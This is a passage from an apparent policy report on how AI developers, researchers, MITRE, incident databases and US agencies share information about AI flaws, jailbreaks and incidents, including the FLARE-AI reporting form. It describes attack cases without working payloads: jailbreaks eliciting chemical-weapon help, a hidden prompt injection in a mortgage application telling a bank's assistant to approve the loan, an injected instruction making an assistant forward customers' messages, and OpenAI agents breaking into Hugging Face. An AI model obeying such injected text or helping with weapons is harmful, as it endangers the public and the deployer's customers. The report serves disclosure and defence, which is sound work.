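In June, Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional committee that members had been careful even in discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it, according to Just Security. This is consistent with the April report, which concerned detection. Two developers can compare signs of copying and then decide separately whom to block. Agreeing to block a customer, or to keep a new model from most customers for a while, is legally much riskier.

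There is little evidence that the exchange has stopped much copying. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model while developing Kimi K3. Meserole told Congress that American models were once 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones, and that distillation had helped cut that lead to between 4 and 6 months. Foreign developers have also improved their own methods, so the smaller lead does not show how much distillation contributed.

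#### Whether a commercial loss makes sharing easier

Distillation reduces the developers' sales, which may explain why three competitors were willing to cooperate against it. Economic models of security sharing predict that firms will withhold warnings because they mostly benefit rivals, but a warning about distillation also benefits the sender. If a copier can learn nearly as much from Google's model as from OpenAI's, OpenAI gains little by blocking the copier unless Google does too. OpenAI therefore has a selfish reason to help Google detect the same accounts.

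Someone who wants help with a biological weapon also needs only one model with weak safeguards. But if an attacker succeeds with Google's model, most of the harm falls on the public, and OpenAI may lose no customers. OpenAI's reason for warning Google would then have to be concern for the public or the industry's reputation, or the hope of getting warnings in return.

The Forum also treats distillation as a safety problem. A copied model can acquire the original's skills without its safeguards, and if the copier releases the weights, anyone can use those skills without a developer watching for misuse. In his written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) argued that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would fail without action on distillation. This concern is reasonable for models that can break into computer systems, but it also serves companies' commercial interest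 in stopping cheap copies.

One example is not enough to show whether money was the decisive factor. Members had agreed to share jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities a year before the report about distillation, and say they have exchanged jailbreaks since. Distillation may be easier to notice from outside because the companies want government help against Chinese competitors and so have reason to talk about it. The legal obstacles also seem greater when the purpose is commercial. Meserole asked in testimony for clearer guidance on information sharing in general, and said it would be especially valuable for distillation.

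The proposed exemption might not remove this difficulty. Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, put forward in June, would exempt companies only if they exchanged information "exclusively" for an AI security purpose. The July bill would similarly require them to prove that addressing a covered risk was their only purpose. A company accused of conspiring against a cheaper competitor would have to persuade a court that it was not also trying to protect its own sales.

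### A closed membership

Only the six member firms may take part in the exchange. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is not a member, and no start-ups or smaller developers are members. Deployers and outside researchers do not receive the warnings, and Hugging Face was outside the exchange when OpenAI's agents broke in.

The Forum's original mandate was wider than sharing among its members. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes the mandate as a trusted mechanism between industry, civil society and government. The Forum calls sharing among its members a first step and is exploring "appropriate" sharing with governments, but has given no date for this. It has announced no plan to give civil society access to the confidential exchange.

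Companies further along the supply chain hope to benefit indirectly. Denise Anderson, head of Health-ISAC, the health sector's sharing centre, supported the July bill in a statement released by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). She said easier sharing about AI threats would protect health care. A hospital benefits if a developer hardens its model after a rival's warning, but the Forum's exchange does not warn the hospital about flaws that have no fix.

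The Forum defends its narrow membership and scope mainly by citing the need for trust. It adds that a small group with a clear subject can bring together the engineers who work on a problem, whereas a larger one may overwhelm them with irrelevant reports. Meserole asked Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of building new ones, because relationships take time to form. The Forum runs one of those channels, so it has a stake in this advice.

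Some of the material is also dangerous. The Forum plans to use the exchange to distribute tools it considers too sensitive to publish. A working method for getting weapons instructions out of a model, for example, is clearly best kept within a small group.

These are good reasons to keep the contents secret, but they do not explain why the Forum publishes no figures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, ask developers to use the Forum's channel heavily and to publish how much they use it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers, so he is familiar with their need for confidentiality. With only six members, monthly figures might reveal which company had just been attacked. An annual total for all six, with the typical time between a warning and a fix, would reveal much less.

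## Reports from outside researchers and the FLARE-AI form

Outside researchers are not part of the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, so they must report a jailbreak to each affected developer separately. Many developers do not accept such reports, and sending one may put a researcher at legal risk.

### Which reports AI vendors accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, the audit that found no disclosure channel at 36 per cent of AI vendors, also examined what the other vendors' policies cover. The researchers took their sample from product lists that Gartner, a market research company, published in nine AI categories. After merging duplicates, they had 264 companies, including model developers, makers of AI apps and data science platforms. They searched company websites, bug bounty platforms (which let companies pay for reports of flaws) and the wider web. They found 168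 policies, some only a contact address, and no channel at the other 96 companies.

The researchers divided each policy into standard elements, such as scope, rewards and legal terms. They identified 48 vendors that mentioned AI vulnerabilities and took 422 passages from their policies. Two researchers separately coded the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of them then coded the rest. The researchers sorted all 264 vendors into three groups.

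| Group | Vendors | What a researcher finds |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | A policy that explains how to report AI flaws, or which ones the vendor accepts |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | A policy that does not mention AI |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | No channel at all (96 vendors) or a refusal to accept AI reports (7 vendors) |

"Restrictive" is a misleading name for the last group, because nearly all of its members have no channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Many are probably young companies that have not set one up. The boundaries between groups are also approximate: the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53, but the audit counts only 48 vendors that mention AI vulnerabilities.

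Vendors whose policies don't mention AI vulnerabilities may still accept reports about them. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, is one of these vendors, but it has fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection. Another 49 use bounty platforms whose forms include AI categories, so a researcher can submit a report but won't know whether the vendor will consider it.

Nine of the proactive vendors, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage AI reports and explain what they want. Another 29 just add AI products or types of attack to an ordinary list. The remaining eight, including OpenAI, offer a separate, unpaid channel for problems with their models.

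Vendors mostly accept reports of flaws that breach conventional security, but are less willing to accept reports of flaws in what a model will say. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, and ten of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection accepted reports of that. Only three of 11 accepted reports of jailbreaks, and one of seven accepted reports of hallucinations, in which a model makes things up. Google's policy says it excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The first reason is reasonable when someone gets a chatbot to swear, but not when the chatbot explains how to make a weapon, because that puts other people at risk.

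The audit covers what a researcher can learn from published policies before sending a report, but not how vendors treat the reports they receive. Ten vendors also ran private programmes whose scope outsiders could not see.

### Safe harbours and secrecy agreements

Testing a model's safeguards usually means trying to get it to produce something the developer's terms forbid. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that the terms may also prohibit reverse engineering or automatic data collection, which researchers may need for their tests. A developer could therefore sue a researcher who was trying to help it.

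A safe harbour reduces this risk. It is a developer's promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules. The promise does not bind prosecutors or other developers whose models the researcher tests. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, 67 per cent of policies that mention AI contain some kind of safe harbour, compared with 18 per cent of other policies. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that researchers who find jailbreaks may not be clearly covered, because many developers exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes.

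*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposed a broader system. Longpre and Appel summarise its main recommendations:

- Developers should refrain from legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke their rules for testing.
- Researchers should use a standard report, which for flaws in a model's outputs would include how often the bad output appears.
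- Developers should accept anonymous reports, and should pay for safety flaws as well as security flaws.
- A new Disclosure Coordination Center should send reports to everyone affected along the supply chain, and set the waiting period before publication.

Few of these protections existed for jailbreaks by August 2026, when Barton-Cooper and Gleave described what the leading developers offered. OpenAI and Anthropic paid for jailbreaks that produced help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement barred them from discussing jailbreaks without the company's permission, even after it had fixed them. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google relied on in-product feedback buttons, which gave users no way to describe a method of attack.

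A non-disclosure agreement can keep a working jailbreak from other developers as well as from attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether a researcher who has signed one may tell a second developer that the same jailbreak works on its model. Because the jailbreak may still work on other models after the first developer has fixed the flaw, there is reason to warn their developers without publishing it.

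Anthropic has a channel with more open terms for reporting jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. It set up the channel after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model within days of its launch. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, send the same jailbreak to other developers, and publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than about weapons-related ones because it faced more outside pressure over the cyber ones.

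Some reports get no answer. SpaceXAI asks people to report problems with its models to a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the address a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The company may have fixed the flaw without telling him, but he could not tell whether the jailbreak was safe to publish.

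Outside evaluators can also set their own disclosure terms. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to give developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities if a specific technical fix is feasible. It counts jailbreaks that work across many kinds of harmful request as security vulnerabilities, but puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. It also keeps its freedom to publish research about flaws. Developers therefore know what to expect, but the policy doesn't protect Transluce from legal action.

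### What existing forms ask for

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four were forms from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the others belonged to security coordinators, public databases and similar bodies. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, nine of whom worked for AI developers. Some of the security researchers among them tried early versions of a new form by reporting real flaws they had found.

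Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The shortest form had seven fields and the longest, from MITRE, had 53. Researchers wanted short forms, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the flaw and decide how urgent it was.

Even long forms could omit details that developers need, such as the model's version and how the reporter had accessed the model. Most forms had only a field for the model's name, or a blank space for further details. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or planned to, which the recipient needs to know to judge how quickly it has to act.

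Longpre and colleagues counted eight systems with a process for sharing reports with other organisations, but did not measure how often anyone used these processes. They found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

### How FLARE-AI works

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) in response to these problems. It is a free, open-source web form for reporting any kind of flaw or incident in a general-purpose AI system. Organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and MITRE advised on it.

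The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions, including whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously. The answers determine the type of report.

| | Someone could use it maliciously | No malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm has occurred** | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| **No harm yet** | Vulnerability | Hazard |

The third question is whether the case involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. If it does, the form stops and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because possessing or sending such material may be illegal even as evidence.

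The reporter then sees only the fields that fit the type of report. For example, someone who reports that a recruitment model marks women down would not have to answer questions about an attacker's methods. Six fields are required, and a full report can have up to 30. Reporters can answer "unknown" where they lack specialist knowledge, and contact details are optional. FLARE-AI also displays the developer's relevant policies so the reporter can identify which one the flaw violates.

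Next, FLARE-AI turns the answers into a machine-readable report in the JSON-LD format. JSON-LD labels each piece of information with a defined term, so a recipient's software can find the model, the severity or the planned publication date before anyone reads the report. A sample report describes an attack that extracted part of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its fields include a high severity rating, instructions for reproducing the attack and the reporter's plan to publish within 30 days. Software can also convert a report into the formats that CERT/CC and vulnerability databases use.

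Finally, FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the models and the type of flaw, and sends the report to those the reporter selects. It does not keep a central copy. Reporters can instead download the file and send it themselves.

Much of this last step was unfinished when FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, call FLARE-AI a demo that delivers reports to only a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it produces a list of recipients and a file, which the reporter has to send.

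### One jailbreak and three developers

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models to help with a cyberattack. As far as the researcher knows, no one has used it yet. Suppose also that the researcher would report it through OpenAI's form for reporting content, Anthropic's vulnerability form and Google's form for AI bugs. The table uses the field counts that Longpre and colleagues recorded.

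| | Required fields | All fields |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| **Three separate forms** | **19–23** | **31–47** |
| **FLARE-AI** | **6** | **17–30** |

With separate forms, the researcher describes the same jailbreak three times, which is tedious but possible in an afternoon. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting it to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

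The bigger problem is that the three companies may treat the reports differently. Google's programme excludes jailbreaks, so its staff may reject the report without testing it. OpenAI's content form is for ordinary users' complaints, so the report may not reach the team that maintains the safeguards. Anthropic may confirm the flaw, fix it and agree that the researcher can publish in 30 days. If the researcher publishes then, the jailbreak may still work on Google's and OpenAI's models. If the researcher stays silent to protect those models, the public is not told about a flaw that attackers may find for themselves.

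On the FLARE-AI form, the researcher answers no to the question about harm, yes to malicious use and no to abuse material, which makes the submission a vulnerability report. The researcher names the three models, explains the method once and says how often it worked on each. FLARE-AI suggests the three developers and CERT/CC as recipients, and each gets the same description and planned publication date.

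Adding a fourth developer as a recipient would take almost no extra work. A full FLARE-AI report isn't much shorter than three separate ones, so most of the benefit comes from reaching more recipients. Sending everyone the same date also makes it easier for them to object if they need longer.

FLARE-AI cannot make Google accept a jailbreak report, and it does not negotiate the publication date or pay the researcher. A researcher who wants a reward has to apply to a developer's bounty programme, where a non-disclosure agreement may prevent them from sending the report to anyone else. A researcher who uses FLARE-AI before applying can still warn everyone, but may lose the bounty.

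Including CERT/CC means that its specialists can look for other affected companies. According to Carnegie Mellon University, reports from FLARE-AI enter VINCE, the system that CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure, and the specialists can also contact companies that build on the affected models. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised on FLARE-AI and leads the university's AI security response team, says that a person who finds a flaw in one system does not usually check whether others share it. CERT/CC can also issue CVE numbers and publish notices, which is how a deployer outside the original exchange is most likely to hear about the flaw.

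### What deployers learn when a vendor fixes its own servers

Some flaws reach a company through software from several other organisations. On 25 July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and gained access to the company's internal code. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how they combined two flaws. The first was in libheif, a software component that decodes images. The developers of the Debian operating system had missed a security fix for it, and the flawed component reached OpenAI's public forum through two other programs. The second was in how people signed in to OpenAI's systems. To prove their access without reading anything sensitive, the researchers used an employee's account to propose a change to OpenAI's code.

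Anyone who runs libheif can check their version and install the fixed one, but the sign-in flaw was on OpenAI's own systems, so customers had no version to check and nothing to install. They could learn about the flaw only from OpenAI or from the people who found it, who published their account 50 days after the break-in.

Most AI models run on the developer's servers, so the developer can fix a flaw for every customer at once, including those who would have taken months to install an update. But deployers may never find out that the flaw existed. Longpre and colleagues note that nobody may be able to reproduce a flaw after the developer has fixed it, so a deployer who hears about it later may be unable to test whether its own product was affected.

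A deployer may still have work to do after such a fix. Suppose a bank's assistant could read customers' messages, and for three weeks an attacker could have used a hidden instruction to make it send them elsewhere. The fix prevents further thefts, but the bank still has to find out whether anyone stole messages during those three weeks. To do that, it needs to know the dates, which data an attacker could have reached and what to look for in its logs. JFrog assured its cloud customers that they were already protected from the Artifactory flaws. They could conclude that they had nothing to install, but not that nobody had used the flaws against them beforehand.

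Deployers may also notice the effects of a fix without knowing what caused them. If a developer tightens a filter to block a jailbreak about poisons, a hospital's assistant might start refusing ordinary questions about overdoses. The hospital's engineers could spend days looking for a mistake in their own software. The developer could save them the search by sending a short notice with the date and purpose of the change, without describing the jailbreak.

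When many companies build on the same technology, a single developer can't fix everything from its own servers. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. The security firm Alt Security said that fixes were available for the five flaws it had identified publicly, but that many of those it had reported privately still had no fix in late November 2026. Until those fixes arrive, deployers don't know which tools to switch off.

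*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* recommends that companies whose products use someone else's model either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or tell researchers which model they use and where to report its flaws. Otherwise, a researcher who finds a flaw in a shopping assistant may not know that the flaw comes from a model used in hundreds of other products. FLARE-AI does not yet solve this problem, and Longpre and colleagues list flaws that spread through the supply chain as future work.

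### Leaks, weak reports and missing evidence

A collection of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers. FLARE-AI reduces the risk of a leak by not storing reports, but the recipients still store them. In the jailbreak example, three developers and CERT/CC would each have a copy, and a leak from any one of them would expose all three models. The reporter can choose fewer recipients, but then someone would go unwarned. Longpre and colleagues also describe planned connections that would let recipients search for and retrieve past reports. Someone would have to store those reports, which seems hard to reconcile with the promise not to store reports centrally.

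Easy reporting could also produce too many reports. Security researchers who advised on FLARE-AI warned that people might submit the same flaw repeatedly with slightly different prompts. Sending a report to extra recipients takes almost no effort, but each recipient has to read it. If 100 people each sent a weak report to ten organisations, and each organisation spent 15 minutes on it, the reports would take up 250 hours of staff time. The researchers suggested using software to recognise reports with similar meanings. But FLARE-AI doesn't keep earlier reports to compare with new ones, so each recipient would have to do this separately. CERT/CC could save the others some of this work by reviewing reports first, if it had enough staff.

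Large developers would find it easier to handle a large number of reports because they can build software to sort machine-readable ones, while a small company may have one person reading a shared inbox. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they also note that someone could abuse the routing system if it lacked proper access controls. For example, a competitor or a prankster could send false reports about one company's model to many organisations at once.

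There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. After sessions with security researchers, the designers corrected confusing terms and added missing options, but the sessions did not test what developers do with a report. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure by outsiders made software companies release patches faster. Those companies could usually patch the flaw, but several AI developers say they cannot reliably patch jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

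A fair test would compare how long developers take to fix similar flaws reported through FLARE-AI and through their own forms. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports, so the developers and coordinators who receive them would have to supply the dates.

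## MITRE's anonymised exchange and the public incident databases

A bank that runs a customer-service assistant could learn a lot from the failures of other companies' assistants. Its main options are to apply to join a confidential exchange set up by MITRE, the non-profit that runs CVE, or to search public databases, most of which draw on press reports. The exchange should offer more technical detail, but outsiders know almost nothing about how well it works. The public databases hold thousands of incidents but are a poor guide to which harms are most common.

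### How MITRE handles a report

MITRE (2024) announced AI Incident Sharing on 2 October 2024. It developed the exchange with more than 15 organisations through its Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a company-funded research body. The exchange covers accidents as well as attacks.

Anyone can submit an incident on a public website. According to *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) by Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, the form covers the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the organisation detected the incident. Christina Liaghati of MITRE said the form deliberately had few required fields, according to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*. Longpre and colleagues later counted 15 required fields, more than on any other form they studied except the one from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

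According to Liaghati and Baker (2024), the organisation then shares the incident under a data sharing agreement, and MITRE stores it in a protected database. MITRE can anonymise the report and pass it to a "trusted community" of recipients. The form does not accept anonymous reports, so MITRE knows who sent each one and can ask follow-up questions, but the other companies do not know who the sender is. In its public descriptions, MITRE does not specify which details it removes.

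Submitting a report can also give an organisation access to other organisations' reports. According to IT Brew, a company that submits an incident becomes a recipient, but in its announcement MITRE promises only to consider the company for membership. Either arrangement resembles the contributor-only rule in the example of developers A and B, and is as easy to cheat. MITRE also invited companies to submit successful red-teaming exercises, in which they attack their own systems. This lets a company contribute before anyone has attacked it, but recipients may end up with more reports of exercises than of real incidents.

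### The STIX format

MITRE based its reports on STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard machine-readable format for describing cyberattacks. A companion standard, TAXII, lets computers send this information to each other, according to US-CERT's *How to share Cyber Threat Information through AIS*. STIX divides a report into objects, such as the victim, the attacker, a vulnerability or an indicator, and records how they are related. A bundle is a set of these objects in one file.

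ShadowRay was an attack on Ray, open-source software for running AI workloads across many machines. By default, Ray's interface for submitting jobs did not check whether the sender had permission, so attackers who could reach it could run their own code. Colter and colleagues write that security scans missed the problem because people disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability or a feature. Over seven months, attackers stole sensitive information and used victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency. One estimate put the cost of the hijacked machines and computing time at almost $1 billion.

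Suppose a bank was one of the victims and reported the attack to MITRE. The bundle could contain:

- the bank, with its name and sector
- the vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022
- an indicator, such as the address to which the attackers' mining software connected
- a course of action, such as blocking outside access to Ray

MITRE could delete the bank's name and keep the other objects. A recipient's security software could then search its records for the address before anyone read the report.

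STIX needs additions to describe attacks on AI models themselves. *CTI4AI* (2022) added objects for methods of attacking models and for how the target model was built and hosted. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) proposes new fields for threats such as prompt injection and poisoned models. Accidents fit STIX less well. If a recruitment model marks women down, there is no attacker and no indicator, so most of the useful information would probably end up in a written description that software cannot easily search.

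### What the exchange has produced

MITRE has not published how many incidents organisations have submitted, how many organisations receive reports or how quickly reports reach them. It has also not described a case in which a shared report prevented an attack.

In late 2024 Liaghati and Baker were still asking companies to test the submission system, and their trends dashboard was only "notional". In May 2025, *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) listed faster incident sharing as one of four goals for the year. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes what that phase of the work achieved but does not mention the anonymised exchange. The exchange may be operating without publicity because its reports are confidential. But MITRE could publish an annual total without identifying anyone, and would have good reason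 to do so if the total were impressive.

The achievements they list mostly concern ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS classifies each step of an attack by its purpose and technique, so that defenders can look up ways to block it. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), it covers real attacks and realistic demonstrations by researchers, and incident sharing was supposed to help it grow. Since September 2025 ATLAS has also labelled each technique by the strength of the evidence. For example, "feasible" means the technique has worked in research.

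ATLAS is growing. It had 33 case studies in September 2025, including a new one submitted by a user, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and 42 in November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. Cunningham and Dotter report more than 20 new case studies over the whole phase, a move to monthly updates and a first "rapid response" report on an emerging incident. This work is useful, but it is weak evidence that companies are sharing confidential reports, because MITRE can write case studies from published research. The security firm Oligo, for example, had already described ShadowRay publicly.

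The project's supporters have also changed. MITRE named 16 organisations in 2024 and 16 in 2026, but only ten are on both lists. FS-ISAC, the financial sector's sharing centre, is only on the 2024 list. Of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, only Microsoft is on either list.

### The public databases

Four public databases collect AI incidents or flaws. The figures in the table are not directly comparable, because each database counts different things.

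| Database | Main sources | What it includes | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News articles, legal filings and other documents that contributors send in | Alleged harm, or near harm, involving an AI system | 1,460 incidents by mid-2026 |
| AIAAIC Repository | News coverage | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | 1,478 entries in a study from March 2026 |
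| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Groups of articles from a news-monitoring service | Events that caused harm (incidents) or plausibly could (hazards) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards by mid-2026 |
| AVID (AI Vulnerability Database) | CVE records, automated tests and researchers' reports | Vulnerabilities and failures of general-purpose AI, even without harm | 277 reports added in its 2026 relaunch |

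The AIAAIC figure comes from *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026). Most of the others come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Sean McGregor, who founded and runs the AI Incident Database.

Human editors decide what enters the AI Incident Database. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people, an average of about 40 each. Most of these contributors send in incidents they happen to read about, so the database partly reflects what they read. The database also lets organisations involved in an incident add their own account, which can correct a one-sided news story.

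The OECD monitor is larger because language models select its entries, but this also makes its counts less reliable. It processes news in four-day windows, so it may record one event twice if articles about it appear further apart, for example when a lawsuit is filed months after an accident. The monitor also picks up articles about general trends rather than specific incidents.

AVID depends much less on the press than the news-based databases do, and it has a different bias because it contains the flaws that researchers and automated tools look for. Its 2026 relaunch narrowed its scope to general-purpose AI and the software built around it, as Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID*. AVID now files every submission as a "report" and has stopped adding "vulnerabilities", because the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

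### How press coverage skews the record

Before an incident can enter a news-based database, someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it, and tell a journalist or someone else who will report it. The database then has to find the report, and the incident has to fit the database's definition of one. Mengesha and colleagues describe these steps as a six-stage funnel in which biases multiply. If half of all incidents got through each stage, fewer than 2 per cent would reach the database.

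Some incidents are far more likely to be reported than others. A shocking answer from an American chatbot can spread online within hours, but a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country might penalise residents of certain postcodes for years without anyone noticing the pattern.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) found a similar problem when it examined 1,331 child-related incidents from the three news-based databases. It warns that these databases favour sudden, alarming events and probably undercount slower harms, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot. Every account also came from somebody other than the child, such as a journalist or a regulator.

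The number of incidents recorded for a company is hard to interpret too. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) studied companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Of these, only Alphabet was linked to more incidents than OpenAI, which was outside the sample. This could mean that OpenAI's products cause more harm, but they also have an enormous number of users and get a lot of press attention. Databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, according to the study.

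Trends can be even more misleading than totals. Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users. They found eight matching entries in the OECD monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold increase. After they removed duplicates and general articles, only one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

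They then estimated the scale of the problem from OpenAI's published figures and surveys of chatbot use. By this estimate, chatbots gave such responses in about 2.4 million of 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, and in 4 million of 12 million in 2025. The number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds, while their share of conversations fell from 60 to 33 per cent. The estimate is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Still, it shows that the number of news stories is a poor measure of both the amount of harm and the risk to each user.

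*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that the AI Incident Database receives more reports when AI is in the news, and may receive fewer as incidents become routine. A falling count could therefore reflect less press interest rather than fewer incidents.

### One attack in different records

Each kind of record would preserve a different part of what happened to the hypothetical bank in the ShadowRay example. The table is based on what each system collects.

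| Record | What it would contain | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Original report to MITRE | The bank's name, the affected system, what the attackers did and how the bank noticed | Anything the bank did not know or chose not to tell |
| MITRE's anonymised version | The method of attack, the vulnerability and possibly indicators | The bank's name and any details that point to it |
| ATLAS case study | The attack broken down into techniques, with ways to block them | What happened at this particular bank |
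| AI Incident Database or AIAAIC | Press reports, the organisations involved and the type of harm | The bank, unless somebody had named it publicly, and most technical details |
| OECD monitor | News articles sorted by type of harm, possibly spread over several entries | The same |
| AVID | The CVE number, the affected software and the severity | The bank and its losses |

A security engineer checking whether the same attackers have been in the company's systems would get the most help from MITRE's version, if it included indicators. The ATLAS case study would be more useful for preventing the next attack. A journalist or regulator who wants to know who suffered harm would have to start with the news-based databases.

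These databases rarely explain why something went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that insulted minority groups, where the only recorded cause was "distributional bias". To prevent a similar failure, an engineer would need to know much more, such as what data the chatbot learned from. At NIST's workshop in May 2026, Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University also complained about second-hand accounts and missing technical details, according to the abstract NIST published. Her recommendations included a federal database with mandatory disclosure, and confidential ways to submit reports.

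### What anonymity costs

Confidentiality should encourage companies to report incidents they would not want to see in the press. HiddenLayer's survey suggests that fear of a backlash stops some companies from reporting. But removing a company's name often isn't enough to conceal its identity, and removing more details can make the report useless.

Reports are harder to anonymise in a smaller group. Suppose the recipients were the 16 organisations on MITRE's 2026 list, and one of them reported an attack. If the report mentioned a hospital group, the others would know it came from HCA Healthcare, the only one on the list. There are five banks, so "a bank" would be safer, but "an Australian bank" could only be National Australia Bank. MITRE could leave out the sector, but then hospitals would not know that someone was attacking systems like theirs.

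One solution would be to include a detail only if it fits at least five members. With these 16 members, MITRE could say that the victim was a bank but not that it was a hospital group or a telecoms company. With several hundred members, it could say much more. The community may have more than 16 members, because anyone can submit a report and apply to join.

Traces of the attacker are easier to share because they don't usually identify the victim. In the Hugging Face intrusion, an exchange could have circulated the hostname of OpenAI's server without naming Hugging Face. But it would have had to leave out the stolen credentials, because they would have shown whose systems the intruder entered.

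Prompt injections are harder to anonymise because attackers often write them for a particular product. For example, a mortgage application might contain hidden text that addresses a bank's assistant by name and tells it to approve the loan. If MITRE replaced the text with a summary, it would protect the bank's identity, but other banks could not test the attack on their own assistants.

Anonymity also makes it harder to verify reports and ask follow-up questions, as Longpre and colleagues note. The AI Incident Database, which has received 934 anonymous submissions, can accept them because its editors can usually check the article or document behind each one. A confidential report has no such public evidence, so recipients have to trust that MITRE has checked it. They could send questions through MITRE, but this would take time during an attack.

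Removing the company's name from the circulated version does not end the risk of a lawsuit, because MITRE and the company still have the original.

In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues listed anonymisation, aggregation and access controls as work still to be done. Aggregation means publishing only totals, which protects individual companies, but the totals are informative only when there are many reports. Access controls could give different recipients different amounts of detail. In the ShadowRay example, companies that ran Ray could receive the attackers' addresses and a full account of the method, while everyone else received a short warning.

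## The United States government's channels and the planned AI-ISAC

A company that discovers an attack on its AI system can also tell the US government, which may know more about the attacker and can warn organisations that don't belong to a private exchange. Companies usually report to CISA, the cybersecurity agency in the Department of Homeland Security. These reports are voluntary, unlike those that newer state and European laws require. The federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share certain security information, but Congress wrote it with ordinary computer attacks in mind and has let it expire more than once since September 2025.

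### Sending a report to CISA

In January 2025 CISA published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a guide to sharing information about threats to AI systems. Reports go through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with companies and other governments' agencies. According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), the playbook is for organisations that provide, develop or adopt AI, and its categories of useful information also apply to critical infrastructure companies outside the JCDC.

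The playbook contains two checklists. One is for companies that want to warn others about malicious activity or a new attack method before it causes an incident. The other is for reporting a particular incident or vulnerability, and covers how the company found it, which AI systems it affects, the technical evidence and the company's response so far.

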